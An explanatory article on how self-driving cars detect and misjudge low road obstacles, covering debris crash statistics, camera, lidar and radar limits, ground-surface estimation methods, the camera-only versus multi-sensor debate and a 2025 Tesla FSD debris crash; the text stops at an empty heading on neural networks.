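# How Self-Driving Cars Misjudge Unusual Low Obstacles, and What They Do Next

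## What low-profile obstacles are and how a self-driving car handles them

A low-profile obstacle is an object or living being on the road whose top sits near or below the height of a car's bumper (roughly an adult's knee), or a thin barrier that shows very little surface to an approaching car. Examples include a strip of burst tyre, a length of timber, a ladder, a fire hose across a street, a chain between two posts, a hedgehog, and a person who has collapsed in the lane. All of them are small targets for a car's sensors and are often visible only at short range. The right response depends on the obstacle. A driver can usually straddle the strip of tyre, but has to stop for the chain and must never drive over the person.

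A self-driving car's computer steers, accelerates and brakes using data from cameras and other sensors. When a low object lies ahead, the software has a few seconds at most to detect it, identify it and choose a response.

### Debris crashes among human drivers

People have trouble with these objects too. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *The Safety Impact of Road Debris* (2025), the newest US estimate, estimates that debris was involved in about 53,000 police-reported crashes a year from 2018 to 2023, with 5,467 injuries and 72 deaths annually. No national database records whether debris played a part in a crash, so the Foundation's researchers read 901 Michigan police reports, worked out what shares of the possible debris crashes actually involved debris, and applied those shares to national counts. The 95% interval for deaths is 55 to 89 a year, but the true figure could lie outside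 it if Michigan police code crashes differently from police in other states.

| What happened | Crashes a year | Injuries a year | Deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle struck, or was struck by, a falling object | 23,284 | 2,237 | 17 |
| Vehicle struck an object lying in the road | 24,239 | 1,852 | 20 |
| Vehicle avoided an object, then crashed | 5,764 | 1,378 | 35 |

Crashes that followed an avoidance manoeuvre (bottom row) make up about a tenth of the total but 49% of the deaths. They caused roughly six deaths per thousand crashes, against fewer than one per thousand where the vehicle simply hit something lying in the road. These figures don't show that swerving is seven times as dangerous as driving on, because successful swerves never appear in police reports, and drivers probably swerve hardest at the objects that frighten them most. Still, a self-driving car must also choose between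 hitting debris and swerving, and the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety advises that hitting debris can be less hazardous than a sudden evasive manoeuvre.

Government figures for deaths are about ten times higher. The *2023 Secure Vehicle Load fact sheet* from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, gives an average of 732 deaths and about 16,878 injuries a year for 2016 to 2020. *AAA Reminds Drivers to Beware of Road Debris*, written by Elizabeth Carey for a regional AAA motoring club, attributes a later count of 895 deaths in 2022 to NHTSA. The Michigan review alone can't explain the gap. Before the Foundation's researchers excluded any crashes, their pool of possible debris crashes held 1,539 deaths over six years, or about 257 a year, so NHTSA must be counting a broader set of collisions. NHTSA also describes the deaths inconsistently.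 Its fact sheet ties them to objects "not properly secured", while its *Drive Safe* page attributes about 730 deaths to "objects in the road" generally. The Foundation's figure is the better guide to debris in the narrow sense because its researchers read the reports behind it.

Engineering papers on the problem tend to cite older figures. *Lost and Found* (Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues, 2016) cites 25,000 US debris crashes for 2004 and approximately 150 deaths for 2011. The difference between these figures and the current estimates is not reliable evidence of a trend. The Foundation warns against comparing its new results even with its own previous study, because the method changed.

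None of these counts measures low-profile obstacles specifically. The Foundation's count includes sofas and fallen trees, which are not low, and leaves out live animals and people, which may be. Its breakdown by type still gives an idea of what a car is likely to meet. Vehicle parts, overwhelmingly tyres, account for 29% of the Michigan debris crashes, lost cargo for 19%, and tools and building materials such as ladders and lumber for 9%. Police reports list the object as unknown in another fifth of the crashes.

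### Why height does not settle the danger

Ground clearance is the gap between the road and the lowest part of the car between its wheels. It shrinks as people and luggage get in. Tesla's *Dimensions* page for the five-seat Model Y Premium lists 167 millimetres unladen and 122 laden. A typical saloon sits lower than the unladen Tesla. Kelley Blue Book's *2026 Toyota Camry Specs, Features & Options* lists 5.4 inches, or about 137 millimetres.

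A beam 14 centimetres thick, lying lengthways between the wheels, would pass under the empty Model Y with less than three centimetres to spare. It would scrape the Camry, and it would jam under a Model Y loaded for a family holiday. If the beam lay across the lane, the tyres would hit it first, whatever the car's clearance.

An object's material matters as much as its size. Pinggera and colleagues, who filmed a range of lost objects for a public test set, say that these two factors determine how hazardous an object is, but they treat very flat objects, under 5 centimetres, as harmless when scoring a detector. That is reasonable for a scrap of plywood, but a board with screws pointing upwards can be just as flat, and so can a slack chain that a wheel may throw up into the underbody. Conversely, an empty cardboard box may stand 40 centimetres tall and only scuff the paint. An animal may get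 up and run, and a car must avoid a person on the ground regardless of their measurements.

A traversability judgement is a decision about whether a car can safely drive over or through something. To make it, the car's software requires estimates of the object's height, width, stiffness and position relative to the wheels, and some idea of whether it is alive. From 80 metres away, the software may have no good evidence about any of them.

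### Who is driving

People use "self-driving" for two kinds of product, and a missed beam has different consequences in each. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which requires companies to report certain crashes, distinguishes the two using the engineering profession's levels of automation.

Driver assistance covers Levels 1 and 2. A Level 1 system helps with steering or speed, and a Level 2 system can control both at once. At both levels the driver must stay fully engaged, so if the software misses the beam, the driver is supposed to see it and act. An automated driving system (ADS) covers Levels 3 to 5 and performs the whole driving task, usually within set conditions such as a mapped city area. At Levels 4 and 5, everyone in the car is a passenger.

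At Level 3, the human may stop driving but must take over when the system issues a takeover request. This works for problems the software can recognise, such as heavy rain or the end of a motorway, but if the software misses a beam, it won't issue a request.

The two kinds are easy to confuse. Even companies reporting crashes under earlier versions of the order sometimes filed one as the other, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* page. The page also notes that Level 2 systems are already on millions of vehicles.

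### From sensor to brake

The traditional design for an ADS, and for much driver assistance, is a chain of stages, each working mainly from the previous stage's output. The early stages make up perception, the software that turns sensor data into a list of objects and free space around the car.

The car first senses its surroundings. Cameras record images, lidar measures distance with laser pulses, radar measures it with radio waves, and ultrasonic sensors detect objects within a few metres. The output is raw pixels, clouds of points in space, and radar echoes. Software combines these data, at this stage or a later one, so that one sensor's strengths can make up for another's weaknesses. If all goes well, the beam now appears as a few dozen pixels and perhaps a handful of laser points.

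Detection separates objects from the road. It outputs a position and rough size for each candidate object, usually with a confidence score, along with a map of free space. Classification then names each object. Many detectors do both in a single pass, but the distinction is still useful because the two can fail separately. A closed-set classifier has to assign everything to one of a fixed list of classes. If timber is not on the list, a timber beam is an unknown object, and the classifier will either mislabel it or discard it because no class fits well. Some designs include a class for unexpected obstacles of any kind, such as the network in *Detecting Unexpected Obstacles for Self-Driving Cars* (Ramos, Gehrig and colleagues, 2016), which also has classes for free road and background.

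Tracking links successive detections of the same object into a track, which the software uses to estimate the object's speed and direction. The beam's estimated speed should be zero. Prediction uses the tracks to forecast where each object will be over the next few seconds. A dog might move in that time, but the beam will stay where it is.

The planner then uses the forecasts, the free space and the route to choose a path and speed. The car may keep going, slow down, stop or steer around the obstacle. The traversability judgement has to happen during this stage or just before it. Control, the last stage, converts the chosen path into steering angle, throttle and brake pressure, and checks that the car is following it.

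The planner in such a design uses only a list of detected objects, not the image. If the detection stage misses the beam, no later stage can add it to the list, and the car can brake for it only if a separate emergency-braking system has its own route from sensor to brake.

All this repeats many times a second. The system that Ramos and colleagues built ran at 22 cycles a second, during each of which a car at 100 km/h covers about 1.3 metres. How early the beam must appear on the list follows from the stopping distance, for which Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, use a simple formula:

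stopping distance in metres = (s × r) / 3.6 + s² / (250 × f)

Here s is speed in km/h, r is reaction time in seconds and f is the grip of the road, about 0.75 for dry asphalt. Reported average reaction times for automated cars tested in California range from 0.82 to 0.93 seconds. At 100 km/h with a reaction time of 0.9 seconds, the car needs 78 metres to stop, 25 to react and 53 to brake. On a wet road with f at 0.25, it needs 185 metres.

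Some newer systems remove most of the handovers between separate stages. Their developers train one large network, or several linked ones, to turn sensor data into a driving path, and adjust all the stages together based on how well the system drives. In principle, such a system can keep weak evidence of an object that a separate detector would have discarded.

Joint training also makes failures harder to diagnose. When a car with separate stages runs over a beam, an engineer can check the log to see whether the laser points included the beam, whether the object list did, and whether the planner received it and rated it passable. In a jointly trained system, the numbers passed between layers need not correspond to objects. Many of these systems also produce an object list, for the dashboard or for checking, but the path may not depend on it, so finding the beam on the list is weak evidence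 that it affected the path. Engineers instead have to replay the recording with the beam erased or made taller and see whether the path changes. Fixing the failure often requires more training, which can alter the car's behaviour in unrelated situations.

### Misses, wrong labels and false alarms

A miss occurs when perception fails to report a real obstacle or reports it too late. If an ADS is driving at 100 km/h on a dry motorway and completely misses a beam lying across its lane, the planner treats the lane as empty, control holds the speed, and the front tyres hit 14 centimetres of wood. A late report can be nearly as bad. If the beam first appears on the list at 50 metres, the car travels 25 metres while reacting and, by the same formula, reaches the beam at about 73 km/h. The only way to avoid hitting it is to swerve sharply, the kind of manoeuvre that precedes half the deaths in the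 Foundation's data. Under driver assistance, a watchful human who has seen the beam may brake earlier.

A wrong label means that the perception system has detected the object but misclassified it, and the consequences depend on the label. If the classifier labels the beam a plastic bag, the planner may drive straight over it. This is as bad for the tyres as not detecting the beam at all, although the log will show an object in the right place. If the classifier labels the beam a pedestrian, the prediction system has to allow for movement, and the car may brake hard and then wait for the beam to move. Some wrong labels do no damage, because the car will still steer well clear of a beam labelled as a traffic cone. Vassilev and colleagues point to the dangerous reverse of the pedestrian error, in which the software classifies a pedestrian as a stationary object.

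A false alarm is a reported obstacle that is absent or harmless. For example, a car may brake because it mistakes a strip of fresh tar or the shadow of a lamp post for a beam. Drivers call this phantom braking, and the immediate danger is to whoever is following close behind. A flat sheet of cardboard can also cause phantom braking when the car detects it correctly but wrongly treats it as something to avoid.

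With a given detector, a developer can usually reduce misses only by accepting more false alarms, often by lowering a confidence threshold. In their tests on stop signs, Vassilev and colleagues set any detection score below 0.20 to zero, so that the detection no longer counted as evidence. A lower threshold would keep more faint beams, but also more tar strips. Ramos and colleagues favoured caution in another way, through the probability their software initially assigns to an obstacle being in any given strip of the image. They set it at 0.5, although the true value for their test images appeared to be below 0.01.

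## What cameras, lidar and radar receive from a low object

A car that can't steer around an object has to detect it from at least its own stopping distance away:

stopping distance = v·t + v²/(2a)

Here v is speed in metres per second, t is the delay before the brakes take hold and a is the deceleration. This is the stopping formula from the previous section, with road grip converted into the deceleration it allows.

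The examples below assume a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking of 6 m/s², which is firm but a little below what dry asphalt permits. At 110 km/h (30.6 m/s), the car covers 15 metres during the delay and 78 while braking, so it needs 93 metres to stop. At 40 km/h it needs 16 metres. The object in each example is 15 centimetres high, roughly the height of a kerb.

### Cameras

A camera measures the direction that light comes from. Its lens focuses each point of the scene onto a grid of pixels, and an object's height in the image is

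height in pixels = f·h / R

where h is the object's real height, R is its distance and f is the focal length expressed in pixels. With f at 2,000, the 15 cm object is 19 pixels high at 16 metres and about 3 pixels high at 93. Each pixel then covers about 1.7 arcminutes (sixtieths of a degree), while a person with normal eyesight can resolve about 1.

When an object is only three pixels tall, usually just the middle row shows it alone, because the top and bottom rows blend it with the road. Contrast matters too, and low contrast may hide even objects far taller than a length of timber. In 2024 a Tesla under driver assistance drove into a deer standing on the road. Sayan Mitra, an engineer at the University of Illinois, said in Popular Science's *Why are ‘driverless’ cars still hitting things?* that a grey animal against grey tarmac may have given the software too few features to work with.

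A single image contains no direct measurement of distance. Software can estimate it from the pixel row where the object meets the road, if it knows the camera's height and the shape of the road. On a flat road, with the camera 1.4 metres up, the base of an object 93 metres away lies only 30 rows below the horizon. If the car's nose dips by half a degree, the image shifts by 17 rows. Software can also compare successive frames as the car moves, but that takes time. Miller's *Seeing Like a Sedan* describes how Ernst Dickmanns's camera-guided Mercedes of the 1990s needed several frames to place a car that had cut in ahead, a delay that was dangerous at autobahn speeds.

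A stereo pair has two cameras a known distance apart, called the baseline (B). A nearby object appears in noticeably different positions in the two images, and the difference, the disparity, equals f·B/R pixels. A small error in measuring the disparity produces a distance error of approximately

distance error = R² / (f·B) × disparity error

A stereo camera's error in measuring distance grows with the square of the distance. The stereo rig that Pinggera and colleagues used to film lost cargo had a baseline of 21 cm and a focal length of 2,300 pixels. If the software misjudges the disparity by a quarter of a pixel, the distance estimate from such a rig is off by about 20 cm at 20 metres and 4.5 metres at 93 metres.

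Pinggera and colleagues' method detected obstacles as low as 5 cm from 20 metres away, where they are nearly 6 pixels high. With the braking assumed here, a car travelling at about 46 km/h can stop within 20 metres. The detection range was good for 2016 and for two-megapixel images, but motorway driving requires a much longer one.

Newer cameras have more pixels. Waymo (2026), which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, uses 17-megapixel cameras on its sixth-generation system. A reposted news article, *Waymo’s next-gen robotaxi is ready for passengers*, gives 5 megapixels for Tesla's current Hardware 4 cars. If both cameras covered the same field of view, an object would be about 1.8 times as many pixels tall in the 17-megapixel image, so one 3 pixels tall would become nearly 6. The advantage may be smaller, since Waymo uses the extra pixels partly to cover the surroundings with fewer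 cameras, and a wider view leaves fewer pixels for each object.

### Lidar

A lidar fires laser pulses and times their echoes, which take about 0.6 microseconds to return from 93 metres. Unlike a camera it measures distance directly, and its range error grows only in proportion to distance, according to Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*. Its weakness with low objects is the gap between one laser beam and the next. Vertically, the gap is

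beam spacing = R·Δθ

where Δθ is the angle between neighbouring beams in radians. An angle of 0.1° gives a gap of 2.8 cm at 16 metres and 16 cm at 93. The 15 cm object can therefore lie entirely between two beams at the longer distance.

| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Height in image | Gap between beams | Beams striking the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 16 m | 19 pixels | 2.8 cm | about 5 |
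| 60 km/h | 31 m | 10 pixels | 5.5 cm | 2 or 3 |
| 80 km/h | 52 m | 6 pixels | 9.1 cm | 1 or 2 |
| 110 km/h | 93 m | 3 pixels | 16 cm | at most 1 |

The lidar sweeps this one beam sideways or fires others alongside it, so at the same 0.1° spacing a timber one metre wide would return a row of about six points. Those points show that something is there and how far away it is, but not how tall it is, because its top could be up to 16 cm above where the beam hits. That uncertainty is about as large as the ground clearances of 12 to 17 cm, so the points may not show whether the car would pass over the object or hit it.

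Lidar is more likely to miss an object that lies flat. Successive beams from a lidar 2 metres above the road reach the surface 22 cm apart at a distance of 16 metres, but about 7.6 metres apart at 93 metres, so a sheet of plywood can lie between two beams without either hitting it.

Bansal and colleagues propose a separate safety layer that acts when the main neural network misses an obstacle. It finds obstacles using simple lidar geometry, whose limits engineers can work out in advance. The layer should reliably detect any obstacle at least a·x + b high, where x is the obstacle's distance and a and b depend on the lidar. The greatest distance at which it can reliably detect an obstacle of a given height then determines the maximum speed from which the car can stop in time.

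Suppose the detector needs two beams to strike an object, with the 0.1° spacing used here and b set to zero. Two beams are certain to strike the 15 cm object only within 43 metres, which limits the car to about 72 km/h. For a 10 cm object, the height used in Bansal and colleagues' illustration, the limits are 29 metres and 57 km/h. On a motorway, a car with this lidar would have to drive slowly, rely on weaker evidence or risk not stopping in time.

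### Radar

A radar sends out radio waves and times the echoes. The change in their frequency also shows how fast an object is approaching, in a single measurement. Radar is worse at measuring height. The smallest angle it can resolve is roughly its wavelength divided by the size of its antenna, and car radars work at a wavelength of about 4 millimetres. At 93 metres, an antenna 10 cm tall can separate two reflections only if one is about 3.6 metres above the other. To separate the top of a 15 cm object from the road below it at that distance, the antenna would have to be about 2.4 metres tall.

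Radar receives the echo from a low object along with clutter, which is unwanted echoes from drain covers, kerbs, expansion joints and the road itself. Metal reflects strongly, but a tilted flat sheet can send the waves away from the sensor. Dry wood, rubber and cardboard reflect weakly. Even a clear echo doesn't identify the object, since radar can't distinguish an old tyre from a living animal (Popular Science).

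Radar's speed measurement helps distinguish a moving object, but a stationary one approaches at the car's own speed, as does every sign, bridge and parked car ahead. Designers of cruise control and emergency braking long had the software discard echoes from stationary objects, or ignore them until a camera confirmed an obstacle, because a car that braked for every bridge would be undriveable. This filter also discards echoes from a ladder lying in the lane.

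Imaging radars have many more antenna channels and produce something closer to a picture, so they need such a filter less. Waymo says its imaging radar tracks the distance, speed and size of objects in all lighting and weather. Its 2026 announcement doesn't specify the smallest object the radar can detect or the beam spacing of its lidars.

A long quoted range does not necessarily mean that a system can detect a low object at that distance. Waymo (2024) announced that its sixth-generation system, with 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars, would cover the surroundings up to 500 metres away. That range is useful for spotting a lorry, but at 500 metres the 15 cm object is less than one pixel high in the example camera's image, and the example lidar's beams are 87 cm apart.

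### Darkness, rain, dark or thin materials, and hills

A camera depends on light from other sources. At night, signs, lane markings and other cars' tail lights stand out because they reflect headlights or are lit, but unreflective debris is much harder to see, as Miller notes. Dipped headlights reveal a dark object on the road from perhaps 50 metres away, and the example car could stop within that distance from about 78 km/h. Low sun can overexpose the part of the image where the object is. Lidar and radar emit their own signals, so darkness has almost no effect on them.

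Raindrops and dirt on a camera lens blur the image. Droplets in the air scatter the lidar's laser light, which weakens the real echoes and adds false ones, and a wet road reflects much of that light away from the car like a mirror. Radar passes through rain with little loss. Waymo fits its cameras with cleaning systems and says its redesigned lidar can detect objects through heavy spray on freeways, though its announcement includes no test results.

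Rain also increases the distance at which the car must detect the object. If a slippery wet surface halves the example car's deceleration to 3 m/s², it needs about 171 metres to stop from 110 km/h. At that distance the object is less than 2 pixels high, and the gap between laser beams is about twice its height.

Dark materials return little laser light. Burst tyres, the most common debris in the Michigan crash reports, are black rubber, so a lidar may not detect them until they are much closer than its advertised range.

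The difficulty with thin objects is that they fill few pixels and reflect few laser beams. In the camera image, a chain 1 cm thick is just over 1 pixel high at 16 metres and a fifth of a pixel high at 93 metres. If the chain hangs level, it can fall between two rows of laser beams even at 16 metres. If it sags, it crosses several rows but returns only a few isolated points, which look much like noise.

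Sometimes the road itself hides the object. Over a crest shaped like an arc of radius ρ, a sensor at height H has a clear line to the top of an object of height h from at most

sight distance = √(2ρH) + √(2ρh)

On a crest with a radius of 1,500 metres, a windscreen camera 1.4 metres above the road has a line of sight to the 15 cm object only within 86 metres, which is less than the 93 metres the car needs. The limit is 99 metres for a roof lidar at a height of 2 metres and 60 metres for a bumper radar at half a metre. More pixels would not extend the camera's line of sight, so the only remedy is to slow down before the crest.

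A vehicle ahead can hide debris in the same way. In Electrek's *Tesla influencers tried Elon Musk’s coast-to-coast self-driving, crashed before 60 miles* (2025), Fred Lambert recalls hitting a burst lorry tyre in 2020 in a Tesla using Autopilot, an earlier driver-assistance system. The lorry in front had just driven over it, and he had less than two seconds to react. He doesn't know whether the car detected the tyre. At 110 km/h, a car travels 61 metres in two seconds, which is too short a distance to stop in even if it detects the debris immediately.

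### Close to the car and beneath it

The car's body blocks the view of the road immediately around it. If a windscreen camera is 1.4 metres above the road, and the front edge of the bonnet is 1.8 metres ahead of it and 0.9 metres high, the 15 cm object disappears completely once it is within 2.7 metres of that edge. A single roof lidar has a similar blind zone around the car, set by the edge of the roof and the angle of its lowest beam.

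At 40 km/h the car crosses those 2.7 metres in a quarter of a second. The zone matters more when a car starts from rest, since something may have entered it while the car was waiting. Designers cover it with extra sensors low on the body. Waymo places short-range lidars around its cars for this kind of work, where it says centimetre accuracy matters. Many ordinary cars have ultrasonic parking sensors, but these can miss very low objects.

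Few cars have a sensor that covers the ground between their wheels. William Riggs, of the University of San Francisco, told Popular Science that engineers had not thought to put a camera under the Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian in 2023.

### Cameras alone, or cameras with lidar and radar

Companies disagree about whether cameras are enough. Tesla uses only cameras, both in its robotaxis and in Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, its driver-assistance system. Waymo's automated driving system (ADS) combines cameras, lidar and radar.

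Tesla argues that people drive with their eyes and a brain, so good cameras and a good neural network should be able to do the same. Andrej Karpathy, then its head of AI, added in 2019 that people had designed roads, signs and traffic lights for vision. New India Abroad's *Online fury at Tesla VP Elluswamy’s 'need AI, not sensors' claim* (2026) reports that Ashok Elluswamy, who now leads Tesla's AI work, again dismissed the need for lidar at a conference in January 2026. Tesla's approach also cost less. In 2019, by Miller's figures, it added perhaps $2,000 to a car, while a Waymo might have carried more than $100,000 of sensors and computers. Waymo says that its costs have fallen since, but gives no price. Cheaper hardware can go on more cars, which record more rare events for training, presumably including debris.

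Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, goes further and argues that extra sensors make a car less safe. Electrek (2025) quotes him asking which sensor the car should follow when lidar or radar disagrees with the cameras, a problem he calls "sensor contention". Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes him saying that he switched off Tesla's radars because vision had become so good that radar was adding more noise than signal.

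Musk has a point about conventional radar, which can't easily tell a bridge from a stopped lorry. But if you remove a sensor to end the disagreement, the car may still be wrong about the road. When lidar returns six points from a timber that the cameras missed, the conflict is useful if the software has a sensible rule for handling it, such as slowing down until one of the sensors gets a better measurement. Musk also said that disagreement between sensors was why Waymos couldn't drive on highways, but by February 2026 Waymo was describing fully autonomous driving on an expanding network of freeways.

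Waymo's case for using several sensor types rests mainly on conditions in which cameras fail. In a talk covered in TechRadar's *Waymo CEO says camera-only self-driving systems can’t support fully autonomous driving systems*, co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov conceded that a camera-only system can "approximately match" a human driver, but argued that it will fall short of the safety needed with nobody at the wheel. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) lists the need for several sensor types first. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs the company's onboard software, told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that visibility was far better with cameras, lidar and radar together than with any of them removed. Axios gives no measurements to support this, and notes that Waymo's experience doesn't settle the debate.

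Waymo has driven 220 million miles with no one but passengers aboard, and Tesla has reported 380,000 driverless miles, according to Carscoops (2026). Waymo's mileage is strong evidence that its whole system works at scale, but it doesn't show how much lidar contributes, because Waymo also uses detailed maps and different software, and started years earlier.

The most specific evidence against relying on cameras alone comes from the US regulator. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine crashes, one fatal, in conditions such as glare and airborne dust. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not recognise that its cameras were impaired, or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. A low object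 would be no easier to detect in the same glare.

Tesla says it has since eliminated the glare problem by having the software work from the camera's raw photon counts. It also told NHTSA that a separate update to its system for detecting impaired cameras might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA has not yet concluded that there is a defect. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent in July, NHTSA asks Tesla for its maximum detection distances in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, and for everything related to an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". Those distances would be better evidence than anything either company has said in public, particularly if Tesla broke them down by object size.

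The case for using several sensors to detect low obstacles is strongest at night and at town speeds, when a lidar can put several beams on an object that a camera barely registers. The case is weaker on a motorway in daylight. At 93 metres, the example lidar adds at most one row of points to the camera's three rows of pixels, and radar may add nothing unless the object is metal. A higher-resolution camera might help as much there as a second type of sensor. The benefit of extra sensors also depends on the software that combines them. Sandstorm, Carnegie Mellon University's entry in a 2004 US military desert race for driverless vehicles, carried cameras, lidar and radar, but its run ended when its underside got stuck on a rock.

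### The coast-to-coast crash of September 2025

In September 2025, Justin Demaree, who makes videos as Bearded Tesla Guy, and a friend set out to cross the United States in a nearly new Model Y using FSD. About 60 miles into the trip, the car hit a metal ramp on the highway while traveling at roughly 75 mph (121 km/h). According to Dnistran (2025), in *Tesla Fan Attempts Coast-To-Coast FSD Drive*, the car did not brake or swerve, and the impact threw both men out of their seats but did not hurt them.

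FSD is a Level 2 system, so Demaree was responsible for watching the road. Electrek's description of the video says the passenger spotted the ramp well ahead, but Demaree's hands were off the wheel until the last second. Carscoops reports eight seconds of clear warning at 76 mph, which is about 270 metres. A driver who reacted in a second and a half could have stopped in about 150 metres, using the braking assumed above, or had time to look for a gap in the next lane.

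The impact sheared off a bracket on the front suspension, and the car later would not charge. The repair estimate was more than $22,000, but that can't all be clearly attributed to the debris. About $17,000 of it was for the high-voltage battery, which Tesla replaced under warranty after its error codes showed a fault from well before the crash. A technician thought the impact might have made that fault worse.

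None of these reports gives a technical cause. The software, which Electrek identifies as version 13.9, may have missed the ramp, mistaken it for a mark on the road, or detected it and classified it as safe to drive over. The video doesn't show which, because all three look the same from inside the car. The crash also can't show that a lidar would have prevented it. The passenger saw the ramp early, so bad visibility is an unlikely explanation, although human eyes resolve finer detail than many car cameras.

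Some evidence suggests that it was not a freak event. According to Jalopnik, the car-review company Edmunds tested a 2026 Model Y and found that FSD would not avoid debris, so its tester had to steer around it. However, Tesla's *A Cross Country Trip with Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* (2026) describes an owner, David Moss, who drove a Model 3 more than 2,700 miles from California to South Carolina without intervening. That is a real achievement for driver assistance, but it shows how FSD handles debris only if there was some in his lane.

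## How software separates a low object from the road surface

Perception software can find an obstacle by its shape without knowing what it is. Anything that rises far enough above the road counts, even if no engineer anticipated it. Bansal and colleagues argue that this is enough to avoid collisions, because a car that detects which parts of the road are blocked can stop or steer clear without identifying what blocks them. Their argument does not account for harmless low objects, such as an empty carton, which a car relying on shape alone will also brake for.

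### Height above the road

The simplest methods measure height. *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026) describes a lidar version for railway crossings, which relies on the ground being nearly flat and filling most of the view. In a car, the software would work through four steps:

1. Estimate the road surface, for example by fitting a flat plane to the laser points.
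2. Measure each point's height above that surface.
3. Discard every point below a threshold height as part of the road.
4. Group the remaining points that lie close together, and report each group as an obstacle.

Software that discards laser points below a height threshold can miss a real object. Suppose the threshold is 20 cm and a timber 15 cm high lies across the lane. Every laser point on the timber is at most 15 cm above the road, so the software discards them all, and a higher-resolution lidar would not prevent this.

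A lower threshold keeps the timber but also parts of the road. The table below assumes that the software has fitted its plane to the road near the car, and that each lidar sweep contains 50,000 road points with random height errors of 2 cm standard deviation.

| Threshold | 15 cm timber | 8 cm speed hump | Road that steepens by 1% | Stray road points per sweep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cm | deleted | ignored | false alarm from 20 m past the change | almost none |
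| 10 cm | top 5 cm kept | ignored | false alarm from 10 m past the change | almost none |
| 5 cm | top 10 cm kept | reported | false alarm from 5 m past the change | about 310 |

Grouping neighbouring points removes most of the stray ones, since they rarely lie next to each other. But if the software requires at least five points in a group, it will also remove the points from a sagging chain that returned only three.

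A threshold of 10 cm is a sensible compromise only if the plane is accurate. An error of 0.1° in the plane's tilt shifts the estimated surface by 16 cm at 93 metres, the distance the example car needs to stop from 110 km/h. An estimate that is too high puts the timber below the surface, while one that is too low makes bare road look taller than the timber really is.

The gaps between laser beams can also make an object seem lower than it is. At 50 metres, the example lidar's beams are 8.7 cm apart, so the highest beam to hit the timber may strike it anywhere from 6.3 to 15 cm above the road. In about four cases out of ten, no point is above the 10 cm threshold, so the software deletes the timber even though its top is well above that height. Engineers can raise the threshold with distance to limit false alarms, but then the car detects low objects only when it is close to them.

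### Models of an uneven road

Much of the work on low obstacles aims to estimate the road surface more accurately. *LOGOS* (Ming, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main options. A plane or a simple curved surface is quick to fit, but on bumpy ground the software mistakes natural bumps for obstacles. A grid that stores a separate height for each patch of ground follows the bumps better, but it needs enough laser points in every patch, and points are scarce at long range, behind other objects and at the edges of the scan. Neural networks trained to predict the road's height also do poorly where points are sparse or the terrain is unlike their training data.

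Networks that label each laser point by type often make the opposite mistake. According to Ming and colleagues, they tend to label kerbs and small rocks as ground because these objects return few points and look much like ordinary unevenness in the surface.

Ming and colleagues' method slides a small window across the scene and fits a flat elliptical patch to the laser points inside it. It skips windows with too few points and discards patches that don't fit a smooth road. The software blends nearby patches into a continuous surface and measures each point's distance above or below it. It then applies a threshold to that distance, classifying points well above the surface as obstacles and points well below it as holes. Ming and colleagues tested the method on city roads and in mines, and report that it beat earlier ones, particularly where laser points were sparse. A more accurate surface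 lets engineers lower the threshold, but a low object far away may still have too few points around it for the software to estimate the surface well.

### The Lost and Found method

A 2016 method by Pinggera and colleagues detects obstacles without modeling the whole road. It divides a stereo image into small patches and tests whether each one better fits road, which is roughly level, or an obstacle, whose surface is roughly upright.

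The two explanations predict different disparities (shifts between the left and right images). An upright surface facing the car is all at about the same distance, so its disparity is the same from top to bottom. A flat road recedes, so its disparity falls with each image row further up by

change in disparity per row = B / H

where B is the baseline and H is the cameras' height above the road. With the 21 cm baseline of the Lost and Found cameras and an assumed height of 1.4 metres, the change is 0.15 pixels per row. Across the nearly six rows that a 5 cm object covers at 20 metres, the disparity would change by about 0.9 pixels if they showed road, and not at all if they showed an upright face. At 40 metres the difference is only about 0.4 pixels.

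For each explanation, the software finds the plane that best maps the patch in one image onto the other. The road plane may tilt by up to 25° from its reference direction and the obstacle plane by up to 45°. The software then compares how well the two planes account for the pixel brightness, and reports an obstacle if

ln p(image | obstacle) − ln p(image | road) > ln γ

where p is the probability of the observed brightness under each explanation and γ is the decision threshold. A higher γ gives fewer false alarms and more misses. The software makes no decision about patches with too little texture to match, which could include a smooth object of uniform colour.

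Because each patch has its own planes, hills and dips do not disrupt the test as they would if one plane represented the whole road. A simplified version that describes each plane with two numbers cut processing time from about 500 milliseconds to 50.

The software next groups neighbouring obstacle points and divides each group into narrow upright boxes of fixed width. The boxes resemble stixels, an established way of describing a street scene as a row of vertical segments. The grouping step allows larger position errors and requires fewer points at greater distances, so that it doesn't reject a distant object just for being small in the image.

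To test the method, Pinggera and colleagues recorded 112 stereo video sequences in 13 street settings, using 37 kinds of object, including a pallet, a football and a child's toy car. They labelled every tenth frame, 2,104 in all. They chose difficult scenes with uneven roads, distant objects and strong changes of light. The 1,068 test frames show different surroundings from the training frames, and nine of their 35 kinds of object do not appear in training.

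The method's boxes covered about 40% of the area of a typical object at an average of three false segments per frame, much more than the older methods covered. In a scene where the road's slope changed sharply twice, it detected a tyre that the others missed. No method detected a squared timber in the same scene, because the timber was too low.

The camera hardware also limits this kind of detection. *Depth and Image Fusion for Road Obstacle Detection Using Stereo Camera* (2025) reports that ready-made stereo cameras with a fixed baseline could detect obstacles no farther than 10 to 15 metres away. With the braking assumed earlier, a car can stop within 15 metres only if it is travelling at about 39 km/h or less.

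### Adding a neural network

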